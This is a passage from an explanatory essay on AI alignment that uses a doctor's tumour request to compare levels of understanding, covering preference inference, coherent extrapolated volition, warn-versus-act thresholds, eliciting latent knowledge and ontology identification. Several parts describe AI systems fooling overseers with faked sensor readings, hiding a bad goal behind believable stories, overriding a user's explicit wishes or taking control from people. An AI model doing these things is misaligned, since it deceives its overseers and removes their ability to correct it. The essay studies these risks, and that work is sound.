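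Milli and Dragan proved that a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person, in any game where person and robot share a payoff. A literal robot is by definition the best possible partner for a literal person, so swapping in a pedagogic robot can't help. If the person instead starts to teach the literal robot, the pair does at least as well as when both were literal.

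They also used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or carried a two-point penalty per step. Some earned money only for their own route, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing it. The robots had to infer from the routes which colours were safe. When people weren't teaching, the literal robot did better, as the proof implies. It also did slightly better when people were trying to teach, although that difference could have been due to chance.

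Part of the reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of them. In simulations, that much variation cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. People must therefore also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

A better model of the person may not fix this. Milli and Dragan tried one that predicted people's moves much more accurately, and the robot's inferences did not improve. They then proved that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring the goals behind it. In their example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does, but gives the true goals a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 from the other. This is a problem for Level 3, which relies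 on a predictive model to find out what the user prefers.

It is unclear how far the result applies to the doctor. People speak to be understood, so a spoken request may be more deliberately informative than a walk across a grid. The result still suggests that a system should be slow to treat the doctor's silence about the voice as permission to destroy it.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences

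Even a system that could predict everything the doctor would ever do could not deduce what the doctor wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person as a reward, which represents the person's goals, combined with a planner, which turns the goals into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Whatever goals the observer proposes, some planner would turn them into exactly those actions. Here are four accounts of a doctor who reliably chooses treatments that keep patients alive:

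| What the doctor wants | How the doctor chooses | What a machine would do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Patients to live | Picks what serves this goal best | Save patients |
| Patients to die | Picks what serves this goal worst, every time | Kill patients |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed script | Anything at all |
| To perform exactly these actions | Always succeeds | Keep the doctor performing them |

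All four explanations fit everything the doctor does, so more observation will not show which is correct. The doctor who wants patients to die is perfectly irrational, but no action reveals this.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann counted an account as simple if it has a short complete description, the measure Yudkowsky had applied to human values. Reversing both the goals and the planner turns the sensible account into the murderous one but adds almost nothing to the description, so simplicity can't separate the two. The accounts with a script or with made-to-measure goals are also close to the shortest possible, since each is little more than a record of the doctor's behaviour.

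An appendix gives a more natural case. Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house, a hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the tens. She calls either way, even though the two goals are opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, but only if they knew which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

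The claim most open to criticism is that a sensible account of a person's behaviour is longer than the shortest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account has to include the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But they offer this only as a conjecture, and a long account may still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a person's. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one could always replace the laws with a "law" that just lists the events, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics.

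These replies might rule out the account in which the doctor follows a script, but not the one in which the doctor wants patients to die, because that account is always about as short as the sensible one. The comparison with physics also fails here. Two theories that predict the same events are equally useful to someone who only wants predictions, but a machine meant to help has to choose between saving patients and killing them. A follow-up essay, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, explains that the reason for attributing preferences to people in this way is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

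Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the problem was hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these "normative assumptions" and recommends building a few of them into the machine. For example, assuming that people usually do things that help them get what they want would rule out the murderous doctor.

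Milder confusions about what a user wants are harder to rule out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that assumed the student valued short-term pleasures too highly might conclude that the student enjoyed writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

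Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn how simulated people plan, including their biases. They added one of two assumptions, that the person is close to optimal or that the system already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned poorly, and lost more accuracy from this than it gained by learning the biases. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, systems would need a compromise between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

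Mistakes can also reveal a person's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, which reveals their preference, but only to an observer who knows they are an optimist.

Later work has mostly shown how much a system can infer under different assumptions about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning and whose choices improve in the long run. In general, an observer can infer only the person's favourite action in each situation. If a doctor always ends up choosing surgery, the system can't tell whether radiation or no treatment comes second, which is what it needs to know when surgery is impossible. If the observer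 can also assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, the paper's method can estimate the full set of preferences with a guaranteed limit on the error. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports more encouraging results, recovering the values behind people's choices in fine detail using a model of how people choose.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the idea that values are hopelessly complicated. It argues that people value many things as means to others, such as a flu vaccination for staying well, so a system that knows some of a person's values can derive many more. A normal person's attitude to a large catastrophe, for example, should be easy to derive. Deriving values this way would greatly reduce how much a system has to observe. But it depends on people being reasonably rational about means and ends, which is a normative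 assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for.

The doctor may not have one consistent set of preferences for the system to find. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that someone with two competing aims may weigh them differently from one decision to the next without being irrational. A doctor who wants patients to live both longer and more comfortably might choose surgery on Monday and palliative care for a similar patient on Tuesday. A system that looked for a single ranking would have to treat one of those choices as a mistake. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes methods for training language models on people's preferences for treating those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

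Arbital's Level 3 system learns from a large body of online writing, in which people constantly say what they want, what they regret and which of their choices were stupid. Writing is also behaviour, so the proof still applies, and someone has to decide that the system should treat most of it as sincere. That assumption is mild, and making it is much easier than writing out a theory of human bias.

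### Level 4: whether to warn or act

A Level 4 system takes the doctor's preferences from its Level 3 model, adds a fact that the doctor lacks, and predicts what the doctor would then decide. In the case of the slow-growing tumour, a Level 2 system has nothing unexpected to report, because the operation will remove the tumour as the doctor expects. A Level 4 system predicts that the doctor would cancel the operation after learning that the patient would do better without it.

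Arbital advises warning the user instead of acting, except when people have very good reason to trust the system's prediction. To illustrate how good the reason has to be, suppose that a wrong decision about the operation does 100 units of harm. A warning does 1 unit of harm by taking up the doctor's time, but the doctor always decides correctly after it. The system can cancel the operation unasked, warn the doctor, or carry out the request without comment.

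| Chance that the doctor would cancel | Expected cost of cancelling unasked | Cost of warning | Expected cost of operating without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1 | 99.9 |

If *p* is the chance that the guess is right, cancelling without being asked has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *p*). This is less than 1, the loss from warning, only when *p* is above 99%. Operating without comment is best only when *p* is below 1%. For any *p* in between, the system should warn.

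The threshold rises with the stakes. If a wrong decision is a million times as bad as a warning, the system has to be more than 99.9999% likely to be right before it acts unasked. Its actual accuracy must meet the threshold, not just its reported confidence. Suppose a wrong decision is 100 times as bad as a warning, and the system is right only 97% of the time when it reports 99.5% confidence. In those cases, acting does three times as much harm on average as a warning.

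Acting is easier to justify when warnings don't work. If the doctor still decides wrongly 5% of the time after a warning, the expected loss from warning is 6, and the system does better by acting whenever it is more than 94% likely to be right. Warnings may also stop working through overuse. A system that warns about every possibility above 1% will produce mostly false alarms, and a busy doctor will learn to click past them.

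A machine built to maximise the fulfilment of the doctor's goals, as it estimates them, has a further reason to act unasked. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a machine would best serve a less than fully rational person's preferences by taking control away from that person, if only to replace their mistakes with better choices. The advice to warn first doesn't follow from modelling the doctor well, so it has to be a separate rule.

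A warning can also steer someone. In an example from Arbital, a system reports that a much cleverer version of the user would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, which might change the user's mind about some things. Even an ordinary doctor can be swayed by which of a dozen true facts appears first.

### Level 5: extrapolated volition

When Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004, he thought it was not enough for a genie to warn its user about a dangerous wish. He imagined someone giving a genie to Fred, a man from islands where nobody has heard of AI. The genie explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred angrily tells it to stop answering back. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him.

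Yudkowsky first puts Fred in front of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. This is about as far as Level 4 goes, since Fred would agree to box B at once if someone opened the boxes.

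Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the same reasoning to everyone and to much larger changes. Yudkowsky defines it, in terms he admits are poetic, as what humankind would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Thinking faster covers the case of someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way after another week's thought. To illustrate being more the people we wished we were, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but he really hates Steve and believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.

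Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong when extrapolating a person's wishes. The extrapolation may have "spread", when the person could develop in several directions and nobody can predict which. It may have "muddle", when the person would complain whatever they got. Or it may have "distance", when the present person could not understand the result even if it were explained. He wanted distant or uncertain wishes to count more as vetoes than as orders. If our remote descendants valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, that would be a reason not to destroy the world's cheesecake, but not a reason to fill our lives with it.

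In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), "coherent" refers to agreement between people, which is not the same as a majority. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humankind might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If people's wishes conflicted too much for any answer to emerge, he wanted the system to stop safely and visibly rather than guess. He also intended CEV only as a starting point. Its first job would be to work out what kind of system people would want in its place, which might not be an AI.

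A Level 5 system therefore treats the doctor's request only as evidence about the doctor. At every lower level, the request sets the task, even if the system interprets it generously or objects to it. A Level 5 system might cure the patient, or cure everyone with cancer though nobody asked, or leave medicine to doctors because people would rather solve such problems themselves. If the doctor insists on an operation that the extrapolated doctor would reject, the system gives the insistence some weight but can still override it. And if the system extrapolates everyone's volition, this doctor is only one of the billions of people it considers.

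In June 2004, a correspondent suggested treating collective volition as data that an AI would consult to find out what people want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Collective Volition*, replied that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". Such an AI has no separate task that anyone could assign or remove. He allowed for an off-switch during development, and perhaps for a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After that, he expected the programmers to set the system irrevocably in motion.

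Yudkowsky raised many of the objections himself, including that people's wishes might never converge. He hoped they would, because many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact, and because the wishes of people who want good things for everyone reinforce one another, while the wishes of people who hate each other cancel out. His only evidence for this guess was examples such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

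Humankind might also converge on something terrible. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish at heart, they could agree to exclude the other 20% from the process, which Yudkowsky called "a real possibility". He refused to rule this out with a built-in list of rights, because he thought programmers who fixed the answer in advance would be taking over the world and would probably get some of the rights wrong. He also rejected giving each person a separate volition from the start, arguing that a collective process could later decide to leave individuals alone, but a world divided into individual domains could never revise the rules between them. People who believe that rights hold whatever the majority thinks have little reason to accept this, and his main reassurance to them was that the Last Judge could still say no.

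Another objection is that people's present values deserve some loyalty. In the forum discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, one participant says an AI would be wrong to promote extrapolated values that conflict with the ones people actually have. Another answers that people don't know which of their values are ends and which are only means, and that extrapolation is supposed to sort this out. This answer is convincing in the case of the boxes, because nobody wants box A for its own sake, but it is less convincing when the extrapolation imagines how a person would change over fifty years.

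Predicting people in detail might itself do harm, because a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person might be conscious. Yudkowsky thought cruder predictions of whole populations might work instead. He conceded that a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results, particularly about which simulations are conscious, and asked readers to raise the problem again in a year.

Armstrong and Mindermann's later result adds a more basic difficulty. To extrapolate what the doctor would want, a system has to correct the doctor's mistakes and keep the doctor's values, so it must first tell them apart. A Level 3 system that gets this wrong may propose a strange plan, which the doctor can refuse. A Level 5 system would make the same error while simulating years of the doctor's learning and reflection, and then act on the result without asking. The result may also depend on how the system runs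 the extrapolation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions, so a doctor who learned the same facts in a different order might end up wanting something else.

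## Which levels require solving value identification?

The builder of a Level 5 system has to solve value identification in full, because the system acts on its own conclusions about what people would value and nobody corrects it afterwards. At the lower levels, people still supply some of the values. The table below shows how the work divides for the cancer request, with each row adding to the ones above it.

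| Level | What the system must identify | What people still supply | Human concepts it must find in its model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What counts as removing the tumour | A verdict on every effect of the plan | Tumour, patient |
| 1 | Which other things matter | Trade-offs, and anything the list omits | Health, bleeding, pain, speech |
| 2 | What the doctor expects | A verdict on each surprise | The doctor's beliefs |
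| 3 | Why the doctor asked | Corrections when the system guesses wrong | The doctor's preferences, as distinct from mistakes |
| 4 | Which facts would change the doctor's mind | The decision, once they know the facts | Learning a fact, as distinct from being talked into something |
| 5 | What the doctor, or everyone, would want on reflection | Nothing, once the system is running | Better reasoning, and being the person one wishes to be |

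Only Level 5 seems to need a full account of value. Levels 3 and 4 seem to need a model of preferences, which can be imperfect as long as it is used only to flag problems. Levels 0 to 2 seem to need task identification and a few important concepts.

The answer is roughly right for the bottom three levels, because none of them requires ranking outcomes. Even the model of beliefs at Level 2 covers the doctor's expectations, not the doctor's values.

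But these systems can do without most human values only because the doctor has them. If a hospital lets a Level 0 system choose drug doses without review, the system's builders have to build in everything that makes one dose worse than another. How much value identification they need therefore depends on both the system's level and which decisions people keep for themselves.

At the top of the hierarchy, the builders of a system that runs coherent extrapolated volition write a procedure for working out what people value, rather than listing the values themselves. The procedure has to settle whose wishes count, what makes reasoning better and how to combine the results. It may be much shorter than a list of values, but a mistake in it could affect everything the system does.

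### Why generating plans takes a better model than flagging them

Arbital warns that a model of the user's wishes is more likely to fail if it is used to generate plans that people don't fully supervise, so Yudkowsky suggested using it only to flag problems. He gave no figures, but a hypothetical case shows how large the difference between these two uses can be.

Suppose a preference model judges almost every plan correctly, but one plan in 1,000 is fatal and gets a higher rating than any good plan, perhaps because the model mistakes a motionless patient for a comfortable one. If a separate process produces a single plan and the model only reviews it, the chance of getting such a plan is 0.1%, and the doctor still has to approve it. If the system instead searches through many plans and picks the one the model rates highest, the risk grows quickly with the number of plans.

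| Plans searched | Chance that the top-rated plan is fatal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the risk at 0.1% across a search of 10,000 plans, the model could make this mistake on only about one plan in 10 million. The search finds the model's worst errors because the plans it misjudges this way get the highest ratings.

Mistakes also do less harm when the model only flags possible problems. A false alarm wastes a minute of the doctor's time, and a missed problem leaves the doctor no worse off than without the model, provided they haven't started to rely on it.

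A system that flags bad plans can end up generating plans, though, if it discards each flagged plan and tries again until one passes. Suppose 1% of plans are good, 98.9% are bad and get flagged, and 0.1% are bad but pass. Then about 9% of the plans that reach the doctor are bad, and the system discards an average of 90 plans before one passes. A doctor who saw those 90 flags might conclude that something was wrong with the task, but wouldn't get that warning from seeing only the plan that passed.

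Restricting a Level 3 system to flagging problems also gives up much of what makes Level 3 attractive. The system could warn that an operation would make a singer lose their voice, but it wouldn't look for a treatment that preserved it. A reasonable compromise would be to let the system suggest a few plans, since the risk is still modest after a short search, and have the doctor check them like any others.

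Christiano doubted that predictions about people had to be so accurate. In his Arbital exchange with Yudkowsky, he started from a genie that behaves safely as long as it consults a person. He described a "pseudo-genie" that consults the person only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. He argued that the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or the original genie would have failed too. He also thought that even a weak model of people would avoid the worst mistakes, because it would not predict that users would order something that would obviously kill them.

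Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the narrow claim but expected the predictions to fail when they mattered most. He imagined a person looking into ten barrels that the AI cannot see inside. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI still predicts "red". The person finds this absurd, though it was a sensible guess given the AI's evidence. A new moral question may be like the tenth barrel, because the person can see the answer while the system has only their past answers.

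He was more worried about small errors that accumulate. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of instructions. The best single guess is that they won't object, and it is right 99% of the time. But if the rounds are independent, the person has a 63% chance of objecting at least once over 100 rounds, and is almost certain to object over 1,000. A system that always acts on its best guess would never predict an objection. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities would fix this case, but only if the system had estimated the rare answer's probability fairly well.

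### Is a small wish safe after all?

Yudkowsky concluded in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that no wish smaller than a whole human morality is safe. Less than a decade later, he wrote on Arbital that an adequate description of "cure cancer" might be simpler than a description of everything people value. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns a device that acts without showing anybody its plan, while a genie can have a doctor vet its plan.

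Limiting a system's scope also helps, though less than it seems to, because a narrow task can still require broad capabilities. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky hoped that a system with limited tasks would need only limited powers. Its builders could then avoid running a dangerous search instead of having to ensure it returned the right answer. One obstacle he saw is that more power is useful for almost any goal, so a system will tend to acquire it unless its builders prevent this everywhere.

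He has also proposed a task in which the system has to place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not necessarily their molecules, and then do nothing else. Hardly anyone has strong feelings about the strawberries, so the goal contains very little of human morality. But nobody knows how to copy a fruit cell by cell, so the system would have to invent powerful new technology. Success would show that the system is very capable, that its builders can direct it towards a goal of their choice, and that it stops when it has finished.

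The means of achieving a goal can affect values that the goal itself leaves out. A technology that can build a strawberry from raw materials could presumably build many other things, and a plan for using it could affect almost anything people care about. The person vetting the plan would have to consider all of those effects, and might understand little of the plan.

Some critics think the strawberry-copying task is a poor test because a system with good values might fail it. Nearly two people die every second, and a system that could copy a strawberry and cared about those people would want to help them rather than do nothing. If the critics are right, a system can pass without sharing human values, and sharing them may even make passing harder, so the task is a good illustration of how task identification differs from value identification.

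Others object that "nothing else" has no clear meaning, because the system must use some atoms and energy. One answer would be to put the materials in a closed room and require the system not to steer the world outside it. Checking for damage would be easier if the task were for a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. But that task would need far less intelligence, and a person could do it by remote control, so it wouldn't show whether a very powerful system can do its task and nothing else.

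Vetting and limited scope therefore reconcile Yudkowsky's two positions only where people can judge the means as well as the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* exempts limited agents, which fits this reading.

According to Arbital, Yudkowsky still advised thinking about sovereigns first, listing everything that could go wrong, and then checking which problems become easier for a limited task. He feared that people who started with genies would cross problems off the list too soon. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build safely than a genie. But he allowed that almost all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its builders specify. A sovereign would then be only 1% harder, and avoiding value identification would save very little work.

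### "Side effect" may already be a value judgement

To avoid side effects, a system has to know which effects count as side effects. Removing a tumour can keep the patient alive, leave a scar and free a hospital bed. People use their values to decide which of these effects are the purpose of the operation, which are acceptable drawbacks and which don't matter. Christiano therefore saw little hope for a direct rule like "do no harm" unless the system predicted what the user would call harm.

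Yudkowsky replied that the rule could be crude, though the system would then be needlessly cautious at times and ask some needless questions. The system's idea of a side effect would not have to match the doctor's, as long as it included everything the doctor would object to.

This is a good reply for harms that are large by some physical measure, but some terrible harms are physically small. A throat surgeon can ruin a singer's voice by cutting a nerve a few millimetres wide, while the first incision disturbs far more tissue. A report that ranked effects without considering values might list the incision first and the nerve far below it. Adding speech to a Level 1 list would solve this particular problem. The objection therefore shows that a safe system will probably need some information about what people value, even if it never has to rank one outcome above another.

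### The doctor has to find out what the plan does

Vetting also fails if the doctor approves a plan because its consequences look good when they aren't. The forecast might show a clean scan because the treatment hides the tumour from the scanner. The system may be able to predict this, but the doctor needs that prediction included in the forecast.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, call this the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. They imagine a SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery. The controls are too complicated for people, so an AI operates them. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos. The AI learns to predict their ratings and carries out a sequence that scores well.

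This works until the AI finds a sequence of actions in which the diamond disappears but the video looks perfect, because a fake is on the pedestal or something has interfered with the camera. Extra cameras might help for a while, but a more capable AI could find a plan that fooled those too. But to forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented what happened to the diamond. Christiano and his co-authors want to add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

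People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports where the diamond is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

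| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens | Obviously a photograph | No | No |
| The AI's plan swaps in a fake by a method nobody understands | The diamond | No | Yes |

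They differ only in the last case, which people cannot include in the training data because they would label it wrongly. If they included such a case by mistake, training would favour the human simulator, which would reproduce their error.

Christiano and his co-authors make the difference precise by assuming that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network that records which variables depend on which others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator checks which points the diamond occupies and sets the person's variable accordingly. The human simulator sets that variable from the video and the actions, without using the predictor's information about those points.

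They then tried to design a training method that could not produce the human simulator, looking for a counterexample to each attempt:

- A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. But the reporter might learn to simulate a more careful observer, who would catch any trick that a person could invent and still miss the AI's.
- AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor knows. But explaining that knowledge to people might take far more computing than training the predictor did.
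- People could adopt whatever model makes the best predictions. But that model might have no variable for "diamond" at all.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one family of submitted proposals, in which the trainers would reward a reporter if its answers depended strongly on the predictor's internal state. The simplest human simulator ignores that state. But a dishonest reporter could use it as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

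These counterexamples do not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method if they could describe one plausible case where it failed, because they wanted one that would keep working however capable AI became. They thought it quite possible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

The most useful part of their work for the hierarchy is a restriction they call "narrow" elicitation. They ask only for honest answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as "Will the patient be alive in a month?" rather than "Will this be a good outcome?" The doctor can use these answers to vet a plan, judging the predicted results by their own values. At Levels 0 to 2, then, the builders can replace most of value identification with the problem of getting honest answers, which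 is also unsolved.

They suspected that narrow answers might be enough even for a very powerful AI. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can answer the harder questions later. In one sketch, someone uses honest answers to judge only what would happen to them over the next 24 hours. They then pick which of their possible future selves to trust with the next decision. That self picks another, and this continues until one is wise enough to judge the distant future.

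This would let a system pursue something like the aims of Level 5 without its builders first giving it a complete account of value. But a small, unnoticed manipulation at any step could be passed on to every later one. Christiano and his co-authors offered the sketch only to illustrate why narrow answers might suffice.

A more practical worry is that a system's answers may get worse as it works, as Mythos 5's did in the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues. A doctor who questioned such a system halfway through a treatment might learn less than one who asked at the beginning.

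### The request has to refer to something

Even an honest system cannot carry out a request that refers to nothing in its model of the world. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argued that meeting this condition is harder than it sounds, because people's values concern things in their own picture of the world. They care about other people, trees and cars, which they infer from what they see and hear, rather than directly about raw sensations or the positions of molecules.

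Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do. It could adopt the person's picture of the world and make bad predictions, or keep its own more accurate picture, in which the wish may have no meaning.

A similar gap can appear even when everything the request refers to exists. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives a low rank to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but misses killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that people want massacres to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would require them to foresee the results, and someone who had never heard of genes could not judge a plan to edit them. The AI can't fill the gap by watching what people do either, because many people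 care about strangers whom their choices will never affect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* treats this as a problem of generalising from a small sample of what people value.

Suppose a doctor who believes that miasma (bad air) causes influenza asks a system to rid a ward of it. Christiano and colleagues discuss what such a system should say about miasma. If ten people fall ill after a party, it could reasonably say that miasma was there, since something real produced the pattern the doctor has in mind, but it should not say this if someone poisoned the guests. They regard the case as too unclear to count against a method, because the doctor's idea of miasma is too vague to determine the right answer.

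Some of this difficulty would remain even if human values were not vague. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* tests this by replacing human values with a very simple goal. The task is to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. Diamond can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but nobody knew how to write the program.

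Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains where the attempts go wrong. Suppose the AI learns about the world by finding programs that predict what its webcam will show. The best program may contain a detailed model of every diamond on Earth, but the builders don't know where in the program to find the diamonds. If they instead reward the AI when the webcam shows diamonds, it can put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

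The builders might try to fix the AI's model of the world in advance. They could tell it that the world consists of indivisible atoms, represent carbon by the number 6, and have it count every 6 bonded to four other 6s. If the AI then discovers evidence of protons and quantum physics, it cannot consider a universe built from them. It settles on the simplest explanation that still involves indivisible atoms, that a gigantic computer made of such atoms is simulating everything it sees. It then tries to make diamonds outside the simulation and ignores the carbon around it.

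A sensible machine would decide that carbon had been made of protons, neutrons and electrons all along. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" but had no formula for it. Even a formula would leave some choices open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and a machine whose goal is to make diamonds has to decide whether it counts. The page compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once people understand that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. If a hospital system defined "patient" by brain regions, that definition would settle how to treat someone who had lost the use of several. A technical change in the system's model could therefore decide a moral question without anyone noticing.

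A commenter on the page called the problem an artefact of the example, because nobody would sensibly build an AI by writing down a model of physics and marking the diamonds in it. The commenter argued that an AI that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same method to find its programmers again after its model of physics changed. This is a strong reply to the story about indivisible atoms, though it assumes the original learning worked. Arbital also concedes that genies may escape the problem in practice, if their programmers can keep up with changes in how the genies represent the world.

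Wentworth, too, accepts that some concepts pick out real patterns. Even an AI that thinks very differently from people could notice that studying one tree reveals something about others. The concepts of a tumour and a patient probably also pick out real patterns, unlike the concept of a ghost, and a system trained on trillions of words has presumably learned both. Its builders might then refer to them in plain English. But a system can have the concept of a patient without having a goal that refers to patients, so its builders still have to connect the goal to the concept.

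The difficulty therefore begins at Level 0, where the system has to find the tumour. It gets worse at higher levels because nobody can point to a preference the way doctors can point to a tumour on a scan. Whether the lower levels avoid value identification depends partly on how the term is defined, because LessWrong's *value identification* entry lists ontology identification among the expected difficulties. The diamond example suggests treating the two as separate problems, since a machine can face ontology identification even when its goal involves no human values.

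### Trying to do what someone wants

All of this assumes that the builders need to identify values before they switch the system on. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, avoided this assumption by requiring only that an aligned system try to do what its user wants, even if it is still learning what that is. If an assistant buys apples because they believe their employer likes apples, they are aligned with the employer even if the employer prefers oranges. The assistant's goal is to get whatever the employer wants, and apples are only their current guess. Christiano gave the same definition in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety.

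On this view, value identification can be part of the system's job. A Level 3 system could start with a poor model of the doctor's preferences and improve it by asking questions. It would have to judge when to ask by weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares had also considered systems that learn what to value, partly from labelled examples, and found many open problems in that approach.

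Christiano deliberately postponed the question of which outcomes are good. An aligned system may make moral and psychological mistakes, but he thought correcting these was less urgent and would probably require different techniques. Postponing the question is reasonable when mistakes are reversible, as when someone who gets apples can go back for oranges. But a singer whose voice the surgeon has destroyed cannot get it back, even if the system sincerely believed the doctor would approve, so irreversible decisions still need vetting or a much better model.

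The definition also doesn't explain its two main terms, "trying" and "what H wants", where H is the person giving the orders. Builders can't tell what a system is trying to do from its training objective alone. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but that is not what most people are trying to do. Christiano considered "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and wrote that nobody could build an aligned system without making it clearer.

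A system that tries to do what the doctor wants must find the doctor's wants in its model of the world, just as a diamond maximiser must find diamonds. It can't infer them from behaviour alone because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, the same behaviour fits opposite preferences. Its builders can let it learn nearly everything about the doctor's values later, but they must decide beforehand what it should treat as evidence of those values.

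## At which level could an obedient system stop?

A system that only carries out tasks does not need Level 5, where the request no longer sets the task, but its builders still have to choose among the lower levels. A system that knows little about people is simpler to build and less able to deceive them, but the doctor has more to check.

### Reasons to stop low

"Do what the doctor means" is a much more complicated goal than "remove the tumour", and Arbital warns that it would be harder to train and more likely to break. Builders can test a tumour detector on thousands of scans that radiologists have labelled, but nobody can similarly label what a doctor meant.

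Arbital warns that an accurate model of the programmers makes deception easier, which matters most if training goes wrong. A Level 3 system with the right goal has no reason to deceive anyone. But if training has given it a goal its programmers would want to correct, it has a reason to hide that goal and can predict which story they would believe. A Level 0 system with the same bad goal might propose a fatal dose, but it could not work out that the doctor would accept the dose if it were described as harmless.

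A Level 0 system's ignorance is only partial protection. If its builders retrain it on doctors' verdicts, it may learn to mislead people without any model of why this works.

### The behaviorist genie

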